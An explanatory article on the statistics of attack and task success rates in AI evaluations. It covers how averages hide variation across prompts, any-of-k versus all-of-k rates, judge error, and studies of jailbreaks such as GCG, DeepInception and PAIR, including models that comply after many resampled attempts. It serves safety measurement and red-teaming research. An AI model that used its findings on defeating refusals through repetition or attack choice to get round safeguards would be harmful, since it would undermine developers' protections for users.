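# Averaged success rates in AI evaluations when the chance of success varies across prompts

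## What an averaged success rate measures

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gives it a set of requests or tasks, scores the results and usually reports one number, the share that succeeded. For a language model (a program that writes text in answer to a request), the requests might be exam questions and the number its accuracy. In safety testing, the requests are often attacks. A jailbreak is an attack meant to make a model comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. In agent hijacking, the attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) comes across while doing a task for its user. The share of attacks that work is the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators routinely use this figure to claim that one system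 is more vulnerable than another, or that a new safeguard has helped.

Every such rate is an average over requests, and the chance of success can differ between them, so the same rate can describe systems that are very different to defend or attack. For example, a rate of 20% fits both a system that complies with any request one time in five and a system that always complies with a fifth of requests and always refuses the rest.

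### How the number comes about

The evaluator starts with a set of prompts, each a single request or task instance. When there is an attack, the prompt is the underlying goal, such as getting help to build a phishing website, and the text that reaches the model may look quite different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack as either transforming this base prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or rewriting it in an encoding, or changing the system's settings. The system produces a response, and a judge records a 1 if the response counts as a success and a 0 if it doesn't. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or a second language model. One run through these steps is an attempt, and each attempt uses a new response and, if the attack has a random element, a new version of the attack.

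The last step is to turn the verdicts into a share, which evaluators do in different ways. The simplest is to make the same number of attempts on each prompt and divide the number of successful attempts by the total. This estimates the averaged success rate. Other evaluators make k attempts on each prompt and report the any-of-k rate, which is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeded. Papers call this pass@k, ASR@k, Best-of-N or Top-1, and many just call it the attack success rate. The all-of-k rate is the share of prompts on which all k attempts succeeded. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls it pass^k.

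For a model whose responses vary, the three figures can differ widely on the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing a single-attempt rate with an any-of-k rate to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. *The Great Pretender* (2026) includes the number of repeat evaluations in its symbol for the rate. A stricter requirement can lower the rate of an unchanged attack, because prompts that passed once by luck no longer count as successes.

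What an averaged success rate measures depends as much on which cases are included as on the rule for counting them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an average over several attack methods, which measures something different if it also includes the same requests sent without an attack.

### Where chance enters

If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise from the beginning, the number would come out a little different. Chance enters at four points.

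The first source is the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions, so another draw could have given an easier or harder test. This source doesn't affect the fixed-set rate, which is the averaged success rate on exactly the prompts in the test, but it matters if the evaluator wants the population rate, which is the average over the wider population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

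The version of the attack can also vary. Many procedures pick a random suffix or have another model write a new approach each time, and even a plain request can be worded in many ways. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) includes a term for wording in a statistical model of the whole process, and another for the way a wording may help on one item and hurt on another.

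A language model can also respond differently to the same input, refusing once and fully complying the next time, because it normally draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely choice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this source of variation prediction noise, to distinguish it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang remarks that prediction noise can rarely be measured in human subjects, since people, unlike models, cannot wholly forget their earlier thoughts and answer again from scratch.

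The fourth thing that can vary is the verdict. A judge that is itself a language model may score the same response differently when called twice, so *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats repeated calls to one judge as if they were different human raters. Two judges may also disagree consistently, and repeating the calls does not remove the effect of choosing one judge over the other.

The evaluator deliberately chooses the model, its settings and the judge. Messing compares temperature to a dose, which one sets and reports, and the comparison suits all of these choices. Even when these choices, the attack procedure and the prompt (number i in the set) stay constant, chance still affects the version of the attack, the response and the verdict. The probability that an attempt succeeds under these conditions is the per-prompt success probability, p_i.

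The idea goes by several names. In Miller's notation the score on a question is the sum of a part that belongs to the question and a random part that averages out to zero,

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

and when scores are 0 or 1 the first part, x_i, is p_i. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a response sampled for that query shows the behaviour in question. Their query is an exact text. If the prompt is a goal and the attack rewrites the text at every attempt, p_i averages over the rewritings as well, and a goal with p_i = 0.5 might be one on which half the wordings always work and the other half never do. Averages can hide things at this level too.

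With N prompts in the set, the averaged success rate is

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N.

Outcomes vary around the averaged success rate in two ways. The between-prompt variance measures how much the chance of success, p_i, differs from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance measures how much outcomes differ across attempts on the same prompt. For a 0-or-1 outcome, it equals p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest when p_i is 0.5 and zero when p_i is 0 or 1, because every attempt then has the same outcome.

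The evaluator estimates p_i by the share of successes in repeated attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a run of attempts without a success does not imply that the true probability is zero. For example, ten failures in a row are more likely than not on a prompt with p_i = 0.05.

The judge complicates matters further, because p_i is the probability of a success *according to the judge*. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the average, and it carries over to a single prompt. Let a_i be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then

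p_i = TPR × a_i + FPR × (1 − a_i).

On a prompt where the attack never works, a judge with a false-positive rate of 5% produces p_i = 0.05.

### Three test sets with the same average

Suppose three test sets of 100 prompts each, with a judge that makes no mistakes.

- In set A every prompt has p = 0.2.
- In set B twenty prompts have p = 1 and the other eighty have p = 0.
- In set C fifty prompts have p = 0.4 and the other fifty have p = 0.

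The averaged success rate is 20% in all three sets. An evaluator who makes one attempt on each prompt will record exactly twenty successes in set B and about twenty in sets A and C, and can't tell from those totals which set is which. A second attempt on every prompt would begin to distinguish them, because in set B the same twenty prompts would succeed again, while in set A most of the successes would be on prompts that failed the first time.

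Does the difference matter to anyone? That depends on the question, and people bring at least three to a figure like 20%.

The averaged success rate is the chance that the system succeeds on a prompt drawn at random from the set, and it is the same for sets A, B and C. It is the right measure for someone who expects requests much like the test set and wants to know how many will fail. Of ten thousand such requests, about two thousand will succeed and eight thousand will fail, whichever of the three sets describes the system.

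Another question is how often one particular prompt succeeds. An attacker with a single goal would ask this, as would a developer who has promised that the system will refuse a particular kind of request. In set A, every prompt succeeds 20% of the time. In set B, each prompt succeeds either 100% or 0% of the time, and in set C either 40% or 0%, so the 20% average is wrong for every prompt in those two sets.

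Security engineers will want to know how often an attack succeeds when an informed adversary chooses the prompt. Such an adversary knows from their own or other people's earlier trials which prompt is most likely to succeed, and uses it. The success rate is then the highest p_i in the set. Jones and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a sample of queries the worst-query risk.

| Question | Set A | Set B | Set C |
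|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt drawn at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One particular prompt | 20% | 100% or 0% | 40% or 0% |
| The prompt an informed adversary chooses | 20% | 100% | 40% |

The last row assumes that any of the prompts would serve the adversary equally well. This is true if the hundred prompts are different wordings of the same dangerous request, and then the highest p_i is almost all that matters. The assumption fails if the prompts are for a hundred different goals, because someone who wants a phishing website gains nothing from a model that reliably writes insults. For that person, the success rate of one particular prompt is again what matters, and the highest p_i only shows where the system is weakest.

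A study's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate, as distinct from the number it produces. Each of the three questions has a different estimand, and the averaged success rate directly estimates only the first. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to fix the estimand in advance by writing down a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which distribution of goals the attacks come from, and what the attacker knows and can do. A reader can then at least see which of the rows a reported 20% belongs to.

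### Why both ends matter

The near-zero subset is the group of prompts whose success probability lies below a stated small threshold, say 1%. A safeguard may be protecting the system on these prompts, while there may be no protection on the prompts where an attack nearly always works. For system B, the 20% average overstates the danger on eighty prompts and badly understates it on twenty. The average also hides the fact that system B's developer can look for what those twenty prompts have in common and fix it, whereas system A has no such group to start from.

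A prompt's success rate can be near zero because a safeguard stops the attack, because the model lacks the knowledge to comply, or because the judge marks successes as failures. A rate near one may mean that the prompt asks for something the model is allowed to provide. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of supposedly harmful prompts. A model can answer that request without breaking its provider's rules, on any reasonable reading of them. Telling these cases apart requires reading the prompts and the responses.

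A prompt with p = 0.001 will usually produce no successes in twenty attempts, just like a prompt with p = 0. But over ten thousand attempts, an attacker will almost certainly succeed at least once with the first prompt and never with the second.

Harm also varies across tasks, and an average with equal weights ignores that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests AI agents for hijacking. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on that work (2025) compares an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger with one that copies a user's largest files to an attacker, deletes the originals and sends a ransom note. In CAISI's view, a low success rate on the second task is no reason to ignore it. A rate averaged over both tasks gives little information about either.

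### An agent that always fails on the same tasks

The same is true when there is no attacker. Suppose two office agents each have a success rate of 80%. The first always completes the same four-fifths of its tasks and never completes the rest, while the second can do any of the tasks but fails at random one time in five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. With the first agent, it helps to find out which tasks it cannot do and give those to a person, because retrying them wastes money. With the second, retrying usually works, but somebody has to check every result to know when to retry.

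Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and then average over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure has to be reported alongside the success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs more directly, sorting tasks to distinguish those the agent solves every time from those it solves only sometimes.

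Evaluators must also decide what counts as "the same task". An accounts department wants invoices processed, and each invoice is new. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore asks whether an agent handles every instance of a recurring type of task, and notes that an automation which works four times in five still needs supervision. Suppose an agent always fails on invoices in a foreign currency and never on others. It will get the same result every time on ten repeats of one invoice, but mixed results on ten different invoices, some of them in a foreign currency. Both observations are correct, and they differ because the first treats a single invoice as the prompt, while the second treats the whole type of task as the prompt.

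## What the average determines and what it leaves open

The averaged success rate, μ, determines how many successes to expect from a large number of requests. It also limits how many prompts can have a chance of success p near zero or one, but narrowing those limits requires further data. The results below have short, elementary proofs. The examples are again sets A (every prompt at p = 0.2), B (twenty prompts at 1, eighty at 0) and C (fifty at 0.4, fifty at 0), all with μ = 0.2.

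### When the average is enough

Let n users each pick a prompt at random from the set and send it once. Each request succeeds with probability μ, and the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the expected number of successes is

n × μ.

The expected number of successes does not depend on the spread of p. If 10,000 users each pick a prompt independently at random from any one of the three sets, the actual number will usually fall within about 80 of the expected 2,000. The formula for the expected number holds even without independence. For example, if a single user picks one prompt at random from set B and sends it 10,000 times, the expected number is still 2,000, although the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

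If each success also does the same amount of harm, and the harms add up, then total expected harm is that amount times n × μ. Averaging works best here because the evaluator needs no other figure. Broadwater (2026) uses this reasoning in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* to convert an estimated failure probability into an expected number of failures under sustained use.

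An evaluator who uses a test average to predict performance in deployment has to check that the test prompts resemble actual use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines deployment risk as a weighted average of a model's expected loss in two kinds of context. The weights come from deployment, but a passive evaluator only sees samples from a test distribution. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time in one context and 1% of the time in the other. If the bad context makes up 1% of the test and 20% of real requests, the average failure rate is 1.9% on the test and 18.8% in deployment. If the model failed equally often in both contexts, the two averages would be the same. The spread in failure rates therefore matters even to someone who only wants an average, because it determines how far off an unrepresentative test can be.

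Harm must also be unrelated to the chance of success. If success on prompt i does harm h_i, the expected harm per request is

mean of (h × p) = (mean of h) × μ + covariance of h and p.

Multiplying the average success rate by the average harm omits the covariance between success rate and harm. Take two equally common requests, one with harm 1 and p = 0.39, the other with harm 100 and p = 0.01. Here μ is again 0.2 and the mean harm is 50.5. Their product is 10.1, but the expected harm is about 0.7. A developer who put most effort into blocking the worst requests would look far worse than they should. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) also weight by the likelihood that someone would carry out the harmful act, and they object to evaluations that treat this risk as uniform across queries.

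Finally, the harms from separate failures have to add up, and they often don't. Once a model has given away a dangerous recipe, giving it away again adds little harm. A single failure may also be a catastrophe that no number of good responses makes up for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier distinction between low-stakes alignment, which concerns behaviour averaged over many actions, and high-stakes alignment, which includes a small number of worst-case actions. It sketches an argument that a developer could make for an AI research agent inside a company. The developer would first argue that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, and then that this fraction cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. The second step relies on the agent working in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each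 fixed period of work, so a few bad actions can do only limited damage. Without such limits, a bound on the average error rate would not be enough. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the largest probabilities, and an average gives these no special weight.

### One attempt per prompt, and two

An evaluator who draws prompts independently at random and makes one attempt on each cannot recover the spread of p, however many prompts there are. Each outcome is 1 with probability μ, the mean of p, and 0 otherwise. Because the draws are independent, the whole record behaves like repeated tosses of one coin that lands heads with probability μ. Any two distributions of p with the same mean therefore generate every possible record with the same probability, and no statistical method can distinguish them. Adding prompts only makes the estimate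 of μ more precise.

This limit applies when only the verdicts are available. A person who reads the prompts may notice that all the successes came from one category, which is evidence that p differs between categories. Within each category, the verdicts alone still don't show whether p varies. Using a fixed list of prompts, as benchmarks usually do, doesn't help much. Repeated runs could distinguish the two sets, because the total for set B would be exactly twenty every time while the total for set A would vary, but each extra run is another attempt on every prompt.

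Variances show what is missing. The variance of a single 0-or-1 outcome is μ(1 − μ), and it has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first part is the average within-prompt variance, and the second is the between-prompt variance. The first equals μ minus the mean of p², and the second equals the mean of p² minus μ², so they add up to μ − μ². This total is 0.16 in all three sets. In set A it is all within prompts, in set B it is all between prompts, and in set C 0.12 is within and 0.04 is between. With only one attempt per prompt, we can estimate only the total, which μ already determines.

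Attempting every prompt twice makes it possible to separate the two parts of the variance. If the attempts are independent, both succeed on a given prompt with probability p², so the share of prompts with two successes estimates the mean of p². Subtracting μ² from that share gives an estimate of the between-prompt variance.

| Expected results of two attempts on each of 100 prompts | Set A | Set B | Set C |
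|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 32 | 0 | 24 |
| Neither succeeds | 64 | 80 | 68 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the idea with a large collection of coins, each tossed twice. If about a quarter of them land on each of the four possible sequences, almost every coin must be nearly fair, since any real variation would produce more double heads and double tails. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair too. Two tosses per coin are far too few to judge a single coin, but they reveal a good deal about the collection. Likewise, the four prompts in set A that succeed twice are no more vulnerable than the rest.

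With t attempts on each prompt and X successes, Tian and colleagues estimate the mean of p² by averaging X(X − 1) / (t(t − 1)) over prompts, which they prove is correct on average. Squaring the observed share X/t instead gives too large an answer, because chance makes the observed shares vary more than the underlying probabilities. In set A, two attempts per prompt produce observed shares of 0, ½ and 1 with a variance of about 0.08, although p doesn't vary at all. Tian and colleagues applied their method to records of about 8,000 dog litters from the Norwegian Kennel Club to test whether some litters are more likely than others to produce males. They estimated the mean of p at about 0.497 and the mean of p² at about 0.249. If every litter had p = 0.5, these would be 0.5 and 0.25, and they could not distinguish their result from that case with the data they had.

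The mean and variance still don't determine the distribution. Let set D have eighty prompts with p = 0.1 and twenty with p = 0.6. Its mean is 0.2 and its mean of p² is 0.08, just as in set C, so two attempts per prompt produce the same expected counts of 8, 24 and 68. But half the prompts in set C never succeed, while every prompt in set D has at least a 0.1 chance of success. A third attempt per prompt would distinguish the sets, because the expected share of prompts with three successes is 3.2% in set C and 4.4% in set D.

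According to *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), when prompts fall into a known number of groups, G, and the prompts in each group share one value of p, an evaluator needs at least 2G − 1 attempts per prompt to determine each group's p and its share of the prompts. That means at least three attempts for two groups and five for three groups. Two attempts are too few for two groups because they give only two independent equations for three unknowns, which are the two probabilities and the share of prompts in the first group.

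Tian and colleagues prove that, for distributions of any shape, t attempts per prompt carry information only about the first t moments of p, which are the means of p, p², and so on up to p^t. The chance of exactly x successes in t attempts is the mean of a polynomial in p of degree t, and those moments determine the mean of any such polynomial. They also show that different distributions can share their first t moments. For any method of estimating the distribution, there is some distribution for which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t), however many prompts the evaluator has. The error is the average distance one would have to shift the estimated probabilities to match the true ones. This bound is 0.125 for two attempts and 0.025 for ten.

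Their method comes within a constant factor of this limit when the number of items is very large. In one test, six or ten records for each of 25,156 flights were enough to recover the distribution of the chance of delay fairly closely. Jailbreak benchmarks often have only 50 or 100 prompts, so an evaluator should not expect similar precision from ten attempts on each. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the usual workaround, which is to assume in advance that p takes a few values or follows a standard curve such as the beta distribution. This gives a definite answer, but part of it comes from the assumption.

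### How many prompts can lie near zero

A single average does put a ceiling on the near-zero subset. Let s be the share of prompts with p at most e. On these prompts the chance of failure, 1 − p, is at least 1 − e, and on the others it is at least zero. The average chance of failure, 1 − μ, is therefore at least s(1 − e), and so

s ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − e).

This is Markov's inequality applied to 1 − p. With an average of 60%, up to 40% of prompts can have p = 0, and up to 40.4% can have p ≤ 0.01. This maximum share can't be lowered without more information, because a set in which a share s of prompts has p = e and the rest have p = 1 reaches it exactly. Set B is an example, with eighty prompts at p = 0. The minimum share is zero if μ is greater than e, since there may then be no near-zero prompts, as in set A.

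This bound is more useful when the average is high. A model that completes 95% of its tasks can have at most about 5% that it never completes, but an attack with an average of 2% may have almost no chance on 99% of prompts. For low averages, it is more informative to limit the share of prompts with a high success probability. By the same argument, the share with p at least h cannot exceed μ/h. In a test of 500 prompts with an average of 2%, no more than eleven can have a success probability of 90% or higher. But there could be eleven, and a developer might reasonably view those differently from a 2% risk on every request.

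A second attempt per prompt tightens the limit on zeros. Let r be the share of prompts with p above zero. The mean of p among them is μ/r, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so the mean of p² over the whole set is at least r × (μ/r)², or μ²/r. Rearranged, this gives

r ≥ μ² / (mean of p²).

For set C the right-hand side is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5, so at least half the prompts have some chance of success. At most half can have none, compared with 80% when only the average is known. Exactly half the prompts in set C have no chance of success, while set D has the same mean and variance but no such prompts. Even when both the mean and the variance are known, the number of such prompts can therefore be as low as zero or as high as fifty.

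All these limits apply to the true μ and the true mean of p². An evaluator who has only estimates of these values must also allow for sampling error.

### Ten attempts on the same prompt

People often have an averaged success rate and want to know how likely an attacker is to succeed with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation for one prompt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The any-of-k rate is the mean of that probability over the prompts, and the all-of-k rate is the mean of p^k.

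*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that replacing p with μ in these formulas does not generally give the right answer. When k is 2 or more, the substitution overstates the any-of-k rate and understates the all-of-k rate unless all the p_i are equal. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve p^k bends upwards, so it lies above its tangent line at μ and touches it only there. The average height of the tangent line over the prompts is exactly μ^k, so the mean of p^k is at least μ^k, with equality only if every prompt has p = μ. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so its mean is at most 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

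| Ten attempts per prompt | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any-of-10 rate | 89% | 20% | about 50% | about 72% |
| All-of-10 rate | about 1 in 10 million | 20% | about 1 in 19,000 | about 1 in 830 |

Putting 20% into the formulas gives the column for set A. With an average of 20%, the any-of-10 rate must lie between 20% and 89%, and the all-of-10 rate between one in ten million and 20%. Sets A and B are at the ends of these ranges. Sets C and D have the same variance but still differ widely, which two attempts per prompt could not have predicted. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) explain why in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* by showing that the chance that k responses are all safe is the k-th moment of the probability of a safe response. The any-of-10 rate therefore depends on ten moments, and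 μ is only the first.

As k grows, the any-of-k rate approaches the share of prompts with p above zero, and how quickly it gets there depends on how many prompts have a very small p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a request with p = 0.01 has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. If instead one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average is also 1%, but the any-of-k rate is still 1% after 400 attempts. An average of 1% is therefore not enough to conclude that persistence will defeat the system on nearly every request.

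Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect in two Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings. The averaged success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Success became less likely on many prompts, but on others its probability rose from practically zero to a small positive value. When a prompt goes from p = 0 to p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rises from 0 to 92%. A prompt that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still almost certain to produce at least one success. A higher temperature seems to have made the models' results less like set B and more like set A.

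The all-of-k rate is just as sensitive. When k rises from one to ten, the lucky passes described in *The Great Pretender* no longer count, so the rate falls almost to zero for set A but stays at 20% for set B.

A judge with a small false-positive rate can also produce a high any-of-k rate by itself. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successful, independently each time. With 50 responses per goal, it would count about 39.5% of goals as successes even if no response was harmful.

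### Independence and the size of the spread

The discussion of repeated attempts has so far assumed that they are independent, which mathematics cannot establish for a real system. Broadwater calls independence a modelling abstraction and notes that a deployed model's outputs may be correlated through shared model state, rate limits or temporary server conditions. Suppose a provider stores its response to each prompt and returns the stored copy when the same text arrives again. Ten attempts at a prompt then amount to one, and set A looks like set B, with about twenty prompts succeeding all ten times and about eighty never succeeding. The evaluator would report a large between-prompt variance in set A, which has none.

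Adaptive attacks break the assumption in a different way. An attacker who studies each refusal before rewriting the request may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so no fixed p applies to every attempt. The any-of-k rate is still worth measuring for such an attack, but the success rate on the first attempt is not enough to calculate it.

Mathematics also cannot determine how much p varies in practice. Sets A to D are invented, and a real system could resemble any of them. The variation can be large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewordings by another language model, Grok-3, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

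## Experiments that repeat the same prompt many times

Researchers have sent the same request to a model dozens to thousands of times to learn how much p varies in real systems. Models often refuse a harmful request at first and comply on a later attempt. The number of requests that eventually count as successes depends on the model, the number of attempts and the judge. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success.

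### Repeating a plain request

Chouldechova and colleagues used Llama 2 to re-examine a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues attacked models only by changing their decoding settings, which govern how a model chooses each next word. These settings include temperature, as well as top-k and top-p, which restrict the choice to the most likely words. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues reused the study's 100 harmful requests, from the MaliciousInstruct collection, and drew about 240,000 responses from each of two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model, enough to estimate p for each request at each setting.

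The averaged success rate stayed nearly flat except at the highest temperatures. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore conclude that the high rates in the earlier study came from generating varied responses and counting a prompt as a success if any of k attempts succeeded, and that the settings did little to raise any single attempt's chance of success. Their evidence covers only one family of older models.

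In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues repeated each request many more times. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, without adding a jailbreak. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, each produced 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. A model trained as a judge scored every response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

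| Model | Requests with a harmful response: one greedy response | Any of 10,000 responses | None of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The first column of figures comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so part of the jump to the next column may come from the change in temperature. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response also rose steadily in all five models as samples at temperature 1 accumulated.

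A request with p = 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts. Most requests in the last column therefore have a p below about 0.0001, and some may have p = 0. This group includes 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and almost none for Llama-3.2-1B.

Llama-3.1-8B could reach 74% even if it rarely complied. If every request had p = 0.000135, the any-of-10,000 rate would be 74%, but the averaged success rate would be about 0.013%. By the inequality in the previous section, this is the lowest average compatible with 74%, and the true average is higher if p varies between requests.

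There is good evidence that the chance of success, p, varies across requests. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it had done so for more. If all requests had the same p within each model, the model with the higher p would have the higher any-of-k rate at every k, and the order could only change by chance. Qwen2.5-7B probably has more requests with a moderate chance of success, and Llama-3.1-8B more with a tiny one. The safer model therefore depends on how many times people try.

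Angell and colleagues used these runs to check a method for estimating small probabilities with fewer responses. The brute-force approach needs more than three million responses per model, which few evaluators can collect. All five models are fairly small, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Comparing attacks with different numbers of attempts

Huang and colleagues also compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 89% for changing the decoding settings and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internal workings to search for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each figure came about.

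For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of search on each request and then sampled one response, so the 31% is a one-attempt success rate. For their own attack, they sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as harmful. The attack succeeded if the judge accepted that response. Its 89% success rate is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses would succeed. By that measure, even a request with p = 0.01 would almost certainly count as a success.

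Both figures may be accurate, but they estimate different quantities, or estimands. GCG's figure estimates the probability that one response to a random request succeeds, while the other attack's figure estimates the probability that at least one of 392 responses does. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the estimands makes sense for the claim in question, and measurement validity requires that each number soundly measures its estimand. The comparison with GCG fails the first condition, so a larger test with narrower error bars would not fix it.

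They suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using 392 of the 500 strings it tried during its search. One could object that the attacks should be compared by computation instead, since a GCG search takes far more of it than sampling a few hundred responses, and an attacker might reasonably care about what they can do with a fixed budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also notes that equal numbers of responses can take different amounts of computation. Either unit is defensible if the evaluator applies it to both attacks.

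The same problem arises when researchers compare an attack with no attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, but sent each unmodified request only once. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the unmodified requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

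Plain repetition may thus account for much of the apparent success of those jailbreaks. However, the two studies used different judges, and text sampled at temperature 2.0 can be incoherent. Some of the 160 requests, such as the question about dating apps, were also harmless, so a model would be expected to answer them.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. DeepInception hides the request in a layered science-fiction story, and the other attack has the model reword the request repeatedly. With one response per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests. Rewording, with five searches of up to five rounds each, succeeded on 64%. The researchers then limited each attack to five responses per request, which gave DeepInception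 five tries and rewording a single search. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewording's fell to 16%. Since the change also left rewording with a single starting point, the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The figures for DeepInception are also weak evidence that p varied between requests. If every request had p = 0.32, five independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 85% of requests, but the observed figure was 66%. With 50 requests and one run, chance could account for much of the gap.

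### Requiring every attempt to succeed

An any-of-k count gives an attack credit for one lucky success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose the opposite rule in *The Great Pretender*. They had noticed that a jailbreak prompt could work in only five of ten attempts even though the published success rate of the attack was 80%. Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), is a product of verdicts for each prompt:

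CAS = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k,

where r_j is 1 if evaluation j returns "harmful" and 0 if it doesn't. CAS is 1 only if all k verdicts are "harmful", and its average over prompts is an all-of-k rate.

The paper tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same. The abstract reports drops of up to 30 points, but the largest drop in the detailed results for this comparison is 24.

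The meaning of these figures depends on whether the judge evaluated ten new responses or the same response ten times. The paper describes the procedure both ways, but the results point to repeated evaluations of the same response. When the judge's temperature was zero, the rate after ten evaluations equalled the rate after one in every combination, and Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge. If the target model had written a new response each time, some responses would very probably have been harmful and others not, so the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge.

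The drop of 12 to 24 points mostly measures how often a judge gives different verdicts on the same response. In one example from the paper, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, each with a 50% chance of a "harmful" verdict. A single round of verdicts rates 85% of the responses harmful on average. Requiring a "harmful" verdict in all ten rounds lowers this to almost exactly 70%, because a borderline response has only about one chance in a thousand of getting ten in a row.

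Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule while building the attack, accepting a jailbreak prompt only after k successes in a row. In their main description, they send the prompt to the target model again each time with a new random seed, which would produce a new response and a new verdict, but their list of parameters mentions only consecutive verdicts. Requiring ten successes instead of one raised the later all-of-10 rate by 12 to 30 percentage points.

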